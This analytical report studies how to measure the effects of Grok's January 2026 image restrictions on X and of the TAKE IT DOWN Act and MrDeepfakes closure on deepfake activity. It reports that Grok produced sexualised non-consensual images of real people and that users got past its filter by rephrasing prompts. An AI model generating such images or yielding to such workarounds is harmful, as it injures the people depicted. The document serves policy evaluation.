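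The timing and content of a jailbreak sometimes show whether it is an adaptation to the safeguard or an outside shock. It probably isn't an adaptation if people were sharing it before the release, but it almost certainly is if it exploits a quirk of the new filter. Many cases will be ambiguous, because someone trying to beat one company's filter may find a method that works on every model. The analyst can then report one estimate that counts the jailbreak as adaptation and another that treats it as an outside shock.

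## Grok's image-editing restrictions on X, January 2026

The restrictions that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, placed on its chatbot Grok in January 2026 raise most of these problems. In the weeks before, people on the social network X had got Grok to turn photos of real people, mostly women, into sexualised images, which it posted in public replies. About half of the images in a late-December sample showed people in very little clothing. By 13–14 January, the share was under a tenth. xAI had introduced a paywall and a filter in between, but the wave of requests was also a fad, so some of the drop may have happened without them.

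### What changed, and where

People could reach Grok's image generator through the @Grok account on X, a private chatbot tab on X, or xAI's separate app and website. The @Grok account answered anyone who tagged it in a thread, and its answers were usually public. Images from the tab, app or website reached other people only if the user shared them, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

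@Grok had been able to edit images since about April 2025. On 23–24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. The button opened Grok's website, where users could alter the picture and post the result on X. Requests to undress people had already begun to spread. Based on searches of X, The Quint's *Grok Put Her in a Bikini* traces the recent wave to a request on 17 December, followed by more from 27 December and hundreds by 30 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates the surge of interest to 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

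On 8 January, xAI limited @Grok's image generation and editing to paid subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the next day that the separate Grok app was still generating images for free. Other image-editing tools on X also remained open to every user, according to a finding by The Verge quoted in Mashable's *Grok says it has restricted image generation to subscribers after deepfake concerns* (2026).

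On 14 January, X announced that it had taken technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the block on editing photos applied worldwide, while a block on generating such images applied only where they were illegal.

The public record and the companies' account disagree about when the filter started and where it applied. According to news reports, a paywall was introduced on 8 January and the filter followed on 14 January. The companies later told the Canadian regulator that xAI had blocked @Grok from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people on 8 January and had extended the block to the X tab, app and website on 14 January. But the research centre CREATe observed at the time that X had announced changes only to the @Grok account.

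Governments were also acting in the same fortnight. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January and the British regulator Ofcom opened one on 12 January. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. California began an investigation on 14 January, and Canada followed a day later. Fear of prosecution may have deterred some users regardless of what the filter did.

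### What researchers counted

Conger and colleagues provide the main figures on volume, based on posts collected by the analytics company Tweet Binder. They counted 311,762 images from @Grok in the nine days before Musk's posts (22 to 30 December) and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days (31 December to 8 January). That is a 14-fold increase, but the earlier period doesn't represent ordinary use because it includes Christmas, the launch of the edit button and the first rise in requests.

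To estimate how many of the later images were sexualised, they ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1–7 January. One model detected women and the other classified whether the image was sexual. They checked the results by manually reviewing a selection. They estimated that at least 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the about 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It counted sexualised images of men and children as well as women, and its definition of "sexualised" covered sexual positions and revealing clothing, including swimwear. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images, or 65% of the sample, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3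 million of all the images Grok posted in that period.

For AI Forensics' first report, *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 20,000 images that @Grok had made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. An AI model classified 53% of the images as showing someone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. AI Forensics then reported a share below 10% for 13–14 January, but its brief doesn't give the sample size for those dates or any figures for the days in between.

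The largest study started five weeks after the second restriction. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled @Grok's public replies at random times each day from 19 February to 27 March and collected 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in about 51,000 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. They looked for non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexualised AI images of real people made without their consent. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which a user had explicitly requested such an image and Grok had complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person shown, the figure is 2.94%.

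| Measurement | Dates | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 Dec–8 Jan | 20,000, at random | Sexualised women, men or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | 525,000 | Sexualised women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 Jan | Not stated | Anyone in minimal attire | Under 10% |
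| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb–27 Mar | 50,041 conversations | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person, fulfilled by Grok | 2.94–3.05% |

### Why these figures don't make a series

The first three figures in the last column describe the same account over overlapping days, yet they range from 41% to 65%. An analyst who read the column as a fall from more than half to 3%, with CCDH's figure as the "before" and the Delft figure as the "after", would be combining a change of definition with any change in misuse.

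The Delft definition is by far the narrowest. A user who asked for a swimsuit picture of themselves or of an invented person would count towards Bouchaud's 53% but not towards the 2.94%. The checking was also stricter. Fontana and colleagues would have reported 5.3% if they had relied on the AI model alone, so human review alone lowered the figure by 42%.

Deleted images are another difference between the two studies. Bouchaud collected the December images on 2 January, within days of their appearance. The Delft researchers couldn't retrieve the images for 1,436 conversations, possibly because users or X had removed them, and removed images are more likely than others to be abusive. If all 1,436 were non-consensual intimate images, the share would rise to about 5.8%, nearly double the reported rate but still far below half.

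Some of the gap between 53% and 3% is therefore probably a real fall, though nobody knows how much. Fontana and colleagues call their figure a post-restriction rate and say that, without earlier data, they can't tell whether misuse had risen or fallen. They published the prompts for their AI model, so if AI Forensics still has the December images and the requests that produced them, someone could apply the Delft definition to both periods. This would take much less work than collecting either dataset, and it would remove the largest obstacle to comparing them.

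Even then, a small number of people could change the result. In the Delft data, 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the confirmed cases, and nine users accounted for a fifth. X Corp. told the Canadian regulator that it had suspended accounts for repeated or egregious violations. If those nine users were suspended around the time the filter changed, the resulting drop in cases of about 20% could be mistaken for an effect of the filter.

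### What the paywall did to volume and to share

The number of sexualised images @Grok posts is the total number of images it posts multiplied by the share that are sexualised. A paywall mainly reduces the total, and a filter mainly reduces the share.

There is fairly good evidence that the paywall reduced the number of images. AI Forensics found that verified users, who are roughly the paying subscribers, made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. A fading fad would have reduced the images from both groups rather than nearly eliminating those from one. If non-payers would otherwise have kept making 78% of the images, the paywall prevented about 78% of the images that would have been made, however much the fad had faded.

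This workaround for the missing counterfactual may overstate the reduction in misuse, because some people probably subscribed so that they could continue. It would also overstate the reduction if casual users, who are less likely to pay, would have lost interest sooner than subscribers even without the restriction.

The fall in the share of images showing minimal attire, from 53% to under 10%, doesn't by itself show that the filter worked, because the people making the images had also changed. Suppose the share among subscribers had always been only 10%. Non-payers would then have needed a share of about 65% to produce the overall 53%, which is plausible for people who had come for the fad. Removing them would have brought the share down to 10% without any filter. AI Forensics could test this by calculating the share for verified users in its December sample.

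Direct observation suggests that the filter contributed to the improvement. After the announcement of 14 January, Conger and colleagues found that the @Grok reply account largely ignored the most typical requests, though it still fulfilled some variants. Horvath reported for NBC News that the account seemed to have stopped making sexualised deepfakes. However, users rephrased their requests, and some of the resulting images would be sexualised without showing anyone in minimal attire. AI Forensics' measure would miss those images, so it may overstate the improvement.

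The surge averaged about 490,000 images a day, and 53% of that is about 260,000 images of people in minimal attire. If only the subscribers' 22% of the volume remained and the share fell to 10%, there would be about 11,000 such images a day, or 96% fewer. This is only an illustration, since it assumes that subscribers kept making images at the same rate.

X Corp. itself reported much less. In March it told the Canadian regulator that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The regulator objected that X Corp. hadn't given the original total. The detection rate had probably changed too, because both companies had been running extra searches for such content since 28 December. If that doubled the share of violations they found, a recorded fall of 50% would mean a true fall of 75%.

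### What an interrupted time series could claim

Tweet Binder's data would allow an interrupted time series of image volume, but the baseline is a problem. A model that starts on 22 December has to fit one straight line through a fairly quiet week and a 14-fold jump. A model that starts on 31 December has only about eight days before the paywall, all during the surge and including New Year's Day. If image volume was still rising on 8 January, the line would project further growth, and the restrictions would look very effective after almost any outcome, whereas if volume had already peaked, the line would slope downwards and the effect would look much smaller.

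The surge may have eased before the paywall. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over 24 hours in the days just before the paywall. The estimate by Conger and colleagues averages about 8,300 an hour over the whole nine days. This is weak evidence because the definitions differ.

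Even if we knew the date of the peak, we also wouldn't know how quickly interest would have faded afterwards. If requests were going to halve every three days from 8 January, they would have fallen by three quarters by 14 January without any safeguard. xAI also acted because the numbers were exceptional, so we would expect some fall from regression to the mean.

In AI Forensics' second sample, the share was already below 10% on 13–14 January, so the measures X announced on 14 January can't have caused most of the fall. An analyst who relied on news reports would have to credit the paywall or the end of the fad, because no other change had been reported by then. But the companies say the filter was applied to @Grok from 8 January, which makes it a strong candidate again. The conclusion therefore depends on an internal date that the regulator published only in June.

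Outside evidence from the first day is mixed. Star Tribune's *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes* reported noticeably fewer explicit deepfakes on Friday 9 January than a few days earlier. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* reports that the centre's analysts took 15 minutes that same day to find two workarounds that people were using.

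Either way, several measures were in effect on 8 January. If the companies' dates are right, the paywall and the filter began together, while staff were also removing posts and suspending accounts. X could partly separate the effects of the paywall and the filter by looking at accounts that had subscribed before 8 January, which were subject to the filter but already had paid access. These accounts made 22% of the images in the surge, or over 100,000 a day, so there would be enough data. A fall in their sexualised images could still be partly due to the fad fading and to any suspensions, as well as to the filter.

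Counting requests would help show whether sexualised images declined because of the restrictions or because a fad was ending. People asked @Grok for images in public posts, which remain visible even when Grok refuses. If sexualised requests stayed high on 9 and 10 January while the images fell sharply, fading interest can't explain the drop. If requests and images fell together, the cause is less clear, since people may stop asking once they see others being refused. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok from late December, so outsiders can gather such data, but they would have needed to do so every day through mid-January, using the same method.

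A synthetic control would do no better here, because no possible donor went through the same surge. The fad was confined to Grok's account on X, and even the largest deepfake forums were tiny by comparison.

### Displacement to the app and website

All of these estimates concern misuse through the @Grok account. Misuse of Grok as a whole could have fallen much less, because the company offered the same kind of image generator elsewhere. When the reply account appeared to be restricted, Horvath found that people could still remove clothing from photos on Grok's X tab, app and website. Switching took almost no effort, because the edit button on X had been sending people to the website since December.

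Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reported on 2,000 user conversations from Grok's website that AI Forensics analysed on 19 January. Most depicted nudity or sexual activity. This is good evidence that the capability remained available, but it doesn't show that anyone had moved there from X, because WIRED and AI Forensics had already described explicit use of the website on 7 January, the day before the paywall. To detect displacement, an analyst would need counts of explicit use on the website from before and after 8 January.

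Web traffic data can't show whether many non-payers moved from @Grok to the Grok website. AIgazine's *Grok beats DeepSeek with 314 million visits in January*, citing the analytics company Similarweb, put visits to Grok at a steady 9 to 11 million a day throughout the month. Non-payers had been making roughly 380,000 images a day through @Grok. Even if each of those images had become a separate visit to the website, traffic would have risen by only about 4%, too little to distinguish from normal daily variation.

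xAI has the records that could answer the question, but it told the Canadian regulator that it had no reliable way to estimate the number of harmful deepfakes from the app and website. Nor did it provide any figures on whether its measures had worked there. It did say that it had extended the filter to them on 14 January.

Later tests suggest that the filter didn't work everywhere. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters prompted Grok after X had announced its curbs. It continued to produce sexualised images even when the reporters warned that the people shown hadn't consented. According to Particle.news' summary, *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts at first and 29 of 43 in a follow-up. These rates show that the filter let some sexualised images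 through, but the reporters chose the prompts, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users got such images. They also don't show how often Grok would have complied in December.

Whether displacement cancels the benefit also depends on the type of harm. AI Forensics reported that the website could produce far more graphic images than @Grok did. But 95% of the posts mentioning @Grok were replies to other posts, so the altered picture often appeared directly beneath the original, where the victim and their followers could see it. Fontana and colleagues point out that @Grok made and published an image in a single step. People who move to the private app have to share the result themselves, and some won't. Public harassment could therefore fall even if the total number of images stayed the same.

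Reports from later in the year are consistent with a partial reduction in misuse. In April, according to NewsX's *Elon Musk's Grok AI under fire*, NBC News found dozens of non-consensual sexualised images that users had posted on X over the previous month. In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos that people had made without the subjects' consent. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes that investigation and adds that researchers thought filters introduced since January had reduced the undressing of real people. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter moderation.

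The dozens of images found show that misuse continued, but nobody can calculate a rate from them. The website hid the dates of its images and kept them private by default, so WIRED couldn't tell how old most of them were or how many more existed. By June, xAI had also added other safeguards, including blocking non-paying users from generating images in one part of the app. The decline that researchers noticed may be due as much to those safeguards as to the January restrictions.

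### Whether national blocks offer a comparison

Malaysia and Indonesia, which blocked Grok while most other countries didn't, can't serve as an untreated group. Their users had already faced the paywall on 8 January, and the block on 12 January was a further, stricter restriction. At best, a comparison with other countries would estimate what a total block adds to a partial one, with only two days of data before X announced its own wider measures.

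Outsiders also can't reliably tell where requests came from. When the Centre for Information Resilience looked up the 20 most prolific accounts in its data from 7 January, it found no location for four of them, and a fifth seemed to be hiding its real location. There may also have been little misuse to measure in the two countries. Malay and Indonesian aren't among the six most common languages Bouchaud lists for posts mentioning @Grok, although many people in those countries may write in English.

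X blocked Grok from generating images of real people in revealing clothing only where such images were illegal. X could therefore make a better comparison, between the change in the number of these images in countries with a relevant law and the change in countries without one. The fad's decline would cancel out if it was equally fast in both groups. That is doubtful, because countries with such laws were also more likely to have regulators and newspapers warning against the practice. X blocked editing photos in this way everywhere, so comparing the change in edited photos would give some idea of how much the two groups differed for reasons other than the block on generated images.

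Only X and xAI have the data needed to estimate the effect properly, including each request's country, the user's subscription status and how the user reached Grok. The European Commission may be able to get this data. On 8 January it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, and it later opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks.

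## The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes

The Grok case offered no good donors, but in a forum with many sections, the other sections can serve as donors. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) used this approach in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* to study sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people who haven't consented. They looked at three forums after the US House of Representatives passed a law against such images and MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for them, shut down a week later. Deepfake activity rose on all three forums relative to other pornography. They concluded that the two events had mostly moved the activity around instead of reducing it.

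### A vote and a closure one week apart

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. The Act doesn't criminalise creating or possessing them, as *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) points out. Platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements.

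The House passed the bill on 28 April 2025. President Trump had already indicated he would sign it, and it became law on 19 May. Platforms then had a year to prepare for the removal duty, so the study covers a period in which publishing the images became a crime but platforms didn't yet have to take them down.

MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. An earlier study had counted 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors over the site's roughly seven-year life. Some press coverage linked the provider's decision to the bill, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say nobody has confirmed the connection.

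The vote and the closure form a compound intervention, and they could easily have had opposite effects. The law might deter people from posting, while the closure might send MrDeepfakes users to other forums. Suppose the law cut a forum's deepfake posts by 200 a week and the closure added 900. The forum would gain 700 posts a week, the same as if the law had no effect and the closure added 700. With weekly data and only one week between the events, no statistical method can distinguish these cases.

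A combined estimate is the right one for judging the law only if the provider dropped MrDeepfakes because of the bill, since the consequences of the closure are then part of the law's effect. If the provider had other reasons, the combined estimate wrongly includes the effects of a closure that would have happened anyway.

### Other genres as donors

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected data for 48 weeks, from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025, and 23 of those weeks came after the House vote. Of the three forums, they named only 4chan, because publicity could send new users to the other two.

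Website A is a large forum for sexual images with a subforum called "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes". Its rules limit that subforum to adults with some degree of fame, so nearly everything in it is a deepfake of a real person. Website B is an imageboard where uploaders tag their own posts, and the study treated the tags "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities" as affected by the law. On 4chan, the series treated as affected was the "Adult Requests" board, where people ask others to find or make sexual images. The researchers read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts there and judged 86.1% to be requests for deepfakes. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

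The main outcome was the number of new posts each week. For Websites A and B, the researchers also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who posted for the first time in at least two months. They couldn't do this for 4chan because its users are anonymous.

The donors were the other sections of the same forum, such as the subforums for OnlyFans and Instagram pictures on Website A. These have a large advantage over series from other sites because gaining users, changing moderators or going offline should affect every section of a forum, including the deepfake section, so much of the change cancels out in the comparison.

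The researchers dropped donors with almost no activity, too little variation or data for fewer than 80% of the weeks. They then ran the usual placebo test, which ranks each series by the ratio of its gap after the vote to its gap before. They excluded any placebo whose squared gap before the vote was more than five times that of the treated series, because a blend that never matched its target is little use for judging what happened later.

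### The estimates

The deepfake or AI series ranked first in five of the seven comparisons.

| Forum and section | Weekly outcome | Average gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes" | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes" | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
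| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Website A's subforum averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the study period, so the gap of 737 is about half its weekly average. The gap is about a third of the weekly average on the 4chan board and about a ninth in Website B's AI category. The "Fakes" and "Celebrities" categories didn't change significantly.

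Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count a result as significant if its p-value is below 0.05 or is the lowest the test allows. The 4chan result meets only the second condition, because the filters left nine donor boards and the p-value therefore couldn't have been below 0.100. The rule becomes more lenient as the donor pool shrinks. With a single donor, a treated series would have an even chance of a "significant" result.

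### Website A began to rise in March

The timing on Website A is the largest problem for a causal reading. Deepfake posts ran below the blend in November and December 2024, began to rise above it in mid-March, and were clearly above it by mid-April. The House voted two weeks later. MrDeepfakes closed about seven weeks after the rise began, so the closure can't have started the rise unless users knew the site was going to close.

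Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro checked for anticipation by backdating, the remedy Abadie recommends. They moved the assumed intervention date back to 16 March, which kept the early rise out of the period used to choose the weights. That date was also the deadline for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content under the UK's Online Safety Act. With backdating, the average gap in posts rose from 737.1 to 762.7 a week, and the gap in newly active contributors fell from 111.2 to 102.7. The ratio used in the placebo test rose from 79 to 635 for posts.

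Most of that jump must come from a smaller denominator, since the average gap hardly changed. The blend matches the fitting period much better once the weeks of early growth are excluded. The evidence for an effect is therefore not eight times stronger, and the p-value stayed at 0.037 because the subforum had already ranked first.

The average gap is more informative. If the rise had started on 28 April, adding six earlier weeks with no gap would have lowered the average from 737 to about 585. Instead, the average increased slightly. Some of that increase may be due to the new weights, but the subforum must have been well above its counterfactual before the House voted.

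Users may have been reacting to the bill in advance, since the Senate had already passed it. They might have expected other sites to close or become stricter, and Website A would have been an obvious place to go because it offers no formal way to request a removal and seems to have its infrastructure in Belize. A rush to post images before publishing them was banned seems less likely, because users would then have had a reason to stop after the ban, and activity on Website A stayed high for months after the bill became law.

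Britain's Online Safety Act could have had the same effect on users of sites that were preparing to comply with it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro accept that backdating can't separate its effect from anticipation of the US law. They attribute the results for Website A to an "ongoing policy window" rather than a single shock.

### AI pornography may have been growing anyway

A simpler possibility is that deepfakes were becoming more popular for reasons unrelated to any law, such as better and cheaper image generators. By the study's counts, about 75,000 of the 104,418 posts ever made in Website A's subforum (72%) came from the study period, which suggests that the subforum was either new or growing very quickly.

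The blend's donors are mostly established genres. Because the blend is a weighted average of them, it can never add more posts in a week than the fastest-growing donor. If deepfakes were growing faster than everything else on the site, the gap between deepfakes and the blend would have kept widening even without the vote.

Suppose the subforum had been gaining 30 posts a week on its blend since mid-March, and neither the law nor the closure had any effect. The gap would have reached 180 posts by the time of the vote and averaged 540 over the next 23 weeks, nearly three quarters of the reported estimate.

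The placebo test does little to rule out other explanations here. It compares the AI section with amateur or vintage pornography, and in 2025 the AI section would probably have behaved differently whatever Congress did. A placebo in time would be more useful. An analyst could take older posts from Website A, pretend that the House had voted in, say, September 2024, and check whether a similar gap appeared. If it did, the 2025 estimate would mostly reflect the growth of AI pornography. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro have released their data and code with the two websites' names removed, so others could start on this, but they would need to collect the earlier months.

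Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reasonably reply that the other two forums didn't diverge early as Website A did. If better image generators had caused the rise in March, we would expect to see it on all three forums. But the timing on the other two is also awkward.

### The outage on 4chan and the tags on Website B

4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April after an incident, and came back three days before the House vote. Activity would have climbed steeply after the vote simply because the site was working again, so a single interrupted time series would be almost useless here. The sibling boards went down at the same time, which makes them attractive donors. Both the requests board and the blend of sibling boards it is compared with returned to their earlier trend around 19 May.

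However, comparing with the sibling boards removes the effect of the outage only if all the boards recovered in the same way. People with unanswered requests may have come back sooner than people who browse cartoons. The outage may also have led some users of the other boards to leave for good, which would lower the blend for the rest of the study. Requests were below the blend before the outage and rose above it soon after 28 April, so something did change, but the outage seems about as likely a cause as the vote.

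More requests also don't necessarily mean more deepfakes. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) studied a thread about sexual deepfakes on another 4chan board from June to November 2025 and found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for images (0.4%) got a reply with an image or a resource for making one. The study's automated labelling probably missed some replies, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw some threads on the requests board with dozens of images. Still, the 4chan figure is better evidence about demand than about the number of new victims.

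On Website B, the number of newly active contributors to the AI category rose right after the two events. Posts dipped slightly until mid-June, then increased sharply until mid-July, which is a long delay if the increase was a response to the April vote.

Changes in tagging could explain some of that increase, because a law against fake sexual images of real people gives uploaders a reason to avoid the "Celebrities" and "Fakes" tags. Posts tagged "Celebrities" fell by about 65 a week relative to their blend, while posts tagged "AI-generated" rose by about 103. If all the missing celebrity posts were deepfakes that people now tagged only as AI, they would account for 63% of the rise. That is a rough upper limit, because the fall in celebrity posts could easily be chance and a single post can have several tags. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say they can't rule out such a shift. They have the usernames,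 so they could check whether people who uploaded both before and after the vote changed their tags.

The "AI-generated" tag was also fairly new, and uploaders may still have been getting used to it. It applies to anything made with AI tools, including pictures of people who don't exist, which the law doesn't cover, so some of the extra posts may not have been misuse.

### Donors that the law also covers

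The TAKE IT DOWN Act may also have affected some of the donors, because it covers real intimate images as well as fake ones. Website B's potential donors included "Voyeur", "Upskirt" and "Downblouse", and many of the people in those pictures probably hadn't agreed to their publication. If the law made uploaders more careful, the blend would fall and the AI category would seem to have grown. For example, if the blend would have been 1,000 posts a week and the law reduced it by 10%, an unchanged AI category would appear to gain 100 posts a week, which is about what the study found.

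This objection is weaker than it looks. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro argue that the law should affect the donors differently from the deepfake sections, and most of the donors are genres in which consent is more common. Deterrence alone could produce a positive gap only if the law removed more posts from the donor blend than from the deepfake section. That seems unlikely, though rerunning the estimate without the most doubtful genres would be an easy check.

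Displacement could cause the opposite error. MrDeepfakes users who joined Website A might also have posted real celebrity pictures there, which would raise the blend and hide part of the increase in deepfakes.

### Whether the two events caused the increase

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write in their results that the passage of the Act "caused a significant increase" in activity on Website B, and they make a similar claim about 4chan. Their discussion of limitations is more cautious. They say that the design can't isolate individual effects, but that the size and persistence of the gaps support the interpretation that regulatory pressure and the closure together caused them.

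Size and persistence aren't very good evidence for this, since steady growth in AI pornography would also produce a large, lasting gap. A site closure would more likely cause a jump that levels off once its users settled elsewhere. The rise in newly active contributors to Website B's AI category fits the timing best, but at 11 people a week it is by far the smallest result.

The study is more convincing as evidence that deepfake activity didn't collapse. If the vote and the closure had together halved deepfake posts on these forums, something else would have had to more than offset the drop on all three. That isn't impossible, given how fast the technology was improving, but a large and lasting deterrent effect should have been visible on at least one of them.

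Even this applies only to a law that nobody had yet visibly enforced, and people who believe they won't be caught have little reason to stop. In October 2025, a 4chan user quoted by Medeiros and colleagues asked whether the new law had led to any arrests, and another user replied that it hadn't.

### Whether activity moved from MrDeepfakes

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also conclude that the pressure "primarily displaced activity across platforms". But they measured activity only on sites that users might have moved to, not on MrDeepfakes itself, and they didn't follow individual users from one site to another.

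MrDeepfakes seems too small for its former users to account for the whole increase. Its 48,734 posts over seven years averaged about 134 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. Website A also gained about 2,560 newly active contributors over the 23 weeks. Only 1,880 people had ever contributed to MrDeepfakes, so even if all of them had moved to Website A, they would account for less than three quarters of that gain.

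These comparisons are rough, because MrDeepfakes may have been much busier in its last months than on average, and people who had only watched videos there may have started posting elsewhere. Someone who posts, stops for two months and returns also counts as newly active twice. But the figures fit some displacement and a lot of growth better than they fit displacement alone.

By the same figures, the forums gained many more posts than MrDeepfakes could have lost, but this doesn't establish that the total number of deepfakes rose. A finished video on a popular site may also reach far more people than a written request that disappears from 4chan within days. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted contributions, not views. They suggest that their estimates are probably a lower bound on the growth in engagement, but this leaves out the audience that MrDeepfakes lost. If that audience was large and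 only some of it moved, fewer people may have seen deepfakes even as more people posted them.

Researchers had scraped MrDeepfakes before it closed, so someone could track its contributors by comparing scrambled versions of their usernames with those on Websites A and B. This would miss anyone who chose a new name, but a cluster of matching names that first appeared there in the week after 5 May would be much better evidence of displacement than a rise in the total.

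Medeiros and colleagues already treat the displacement as established, citing earlier research as showing that laws like the TAKE IT DOWN Act only "shifted" users to other platforms. Their own data can't confirm this, because those data start on 9 June 2025, after both events. They also report that in May 2025 Civitai, a major site for sharing image-generation models, removed models that imitate real people. Mentions of tools and models on the 4chan thread spiked in July and August, which they interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. Any estimate for the summer of 2025 therefore also includes the effects of that removal.

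Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite an older case in support. In 2018, the US Congress passed FOSTA and SESTA, two bills against online sex trafficking, and two large sites for sex advertisements stopped operating within two weeks. A 2022 study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, sex advertisements and visits to offshore sites had increased significantly.

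The sequence is very similar, which makes displacement after MrDeepfakes more believable. It also involved a law and a closure close together, so their effects are hard to separate there too. The 2018 research looked at arrests and violence as well as website activity, which brings it closer to measuring harm. But people who sell sex lose income when an advertising site closes, so they have a strong reason to find another. Many people who post deepfakes on free forums earn nothing from it, and some of them might lose interest.

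### Since the removal duty took effect

The platforms' duty to remove images began on 19 May 2026, and no published study seems to have estimated its effect on abuse. The available checks are of compliance. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reviewed 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline and found some way to report deepfakes on all but one. Having a way to report deepfakes doesn't show that a platform acts on reports, and Indicator notes that X failed to remove the deepfakes researchers flagged in a 2024 test. According to Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), advocates expect it will take court cases to get companies to implement the law properly.

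The start of the duty is another compound intervention. On the same day, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the FTC also sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" sites, which could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) reports that by mid-June prosecutors had also secured a first conviction under the Act and brought a new criminal case. A fall in deepfakes that summer could be due to removals, fear of prosecution or both.

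EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, reports that explicit bans on deepfake pornography in EU countries "appear to have a mild deterrence effect". This evidence is only suggestive, because countries with explicit bans may differ from the others in many ways. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the results from 2025 will hold once enforcement is visible.

Recent website seizures may make it possible to separate the effect of a closure from that of a new law. Federal authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of deepfakes (US Department of Justice, *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). On 14 September, prosecutors in New York announced the seizure of 12 sites with images of 1,200 people (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal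 Websites*, 2026). Two more sites followed in October (US Department of Justice, *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites*, 2026).

None of these seizures came within a week of a vote in Congress. If deepfake posts on the remaining forums jump after each seizure, and jump more when a larger site closes, displacement is the likely explanation. Steady growth in AI pornography wouldn't produce jumps on those dates. Analysts would need to know how active each site was before its seizure, and they would still have to allow for the chance that news of a seizure frightens people on other forums.

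They would also need to collect posts as they appear. Once platforms remove images on request, a scrape done months later will miss more of the older posts than of the recent ones, which will make activity seem to be rising. Records of the removals would help correct for this. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, published in Tech Policy Press, calls on companies to be more open about how they respond to complaints.

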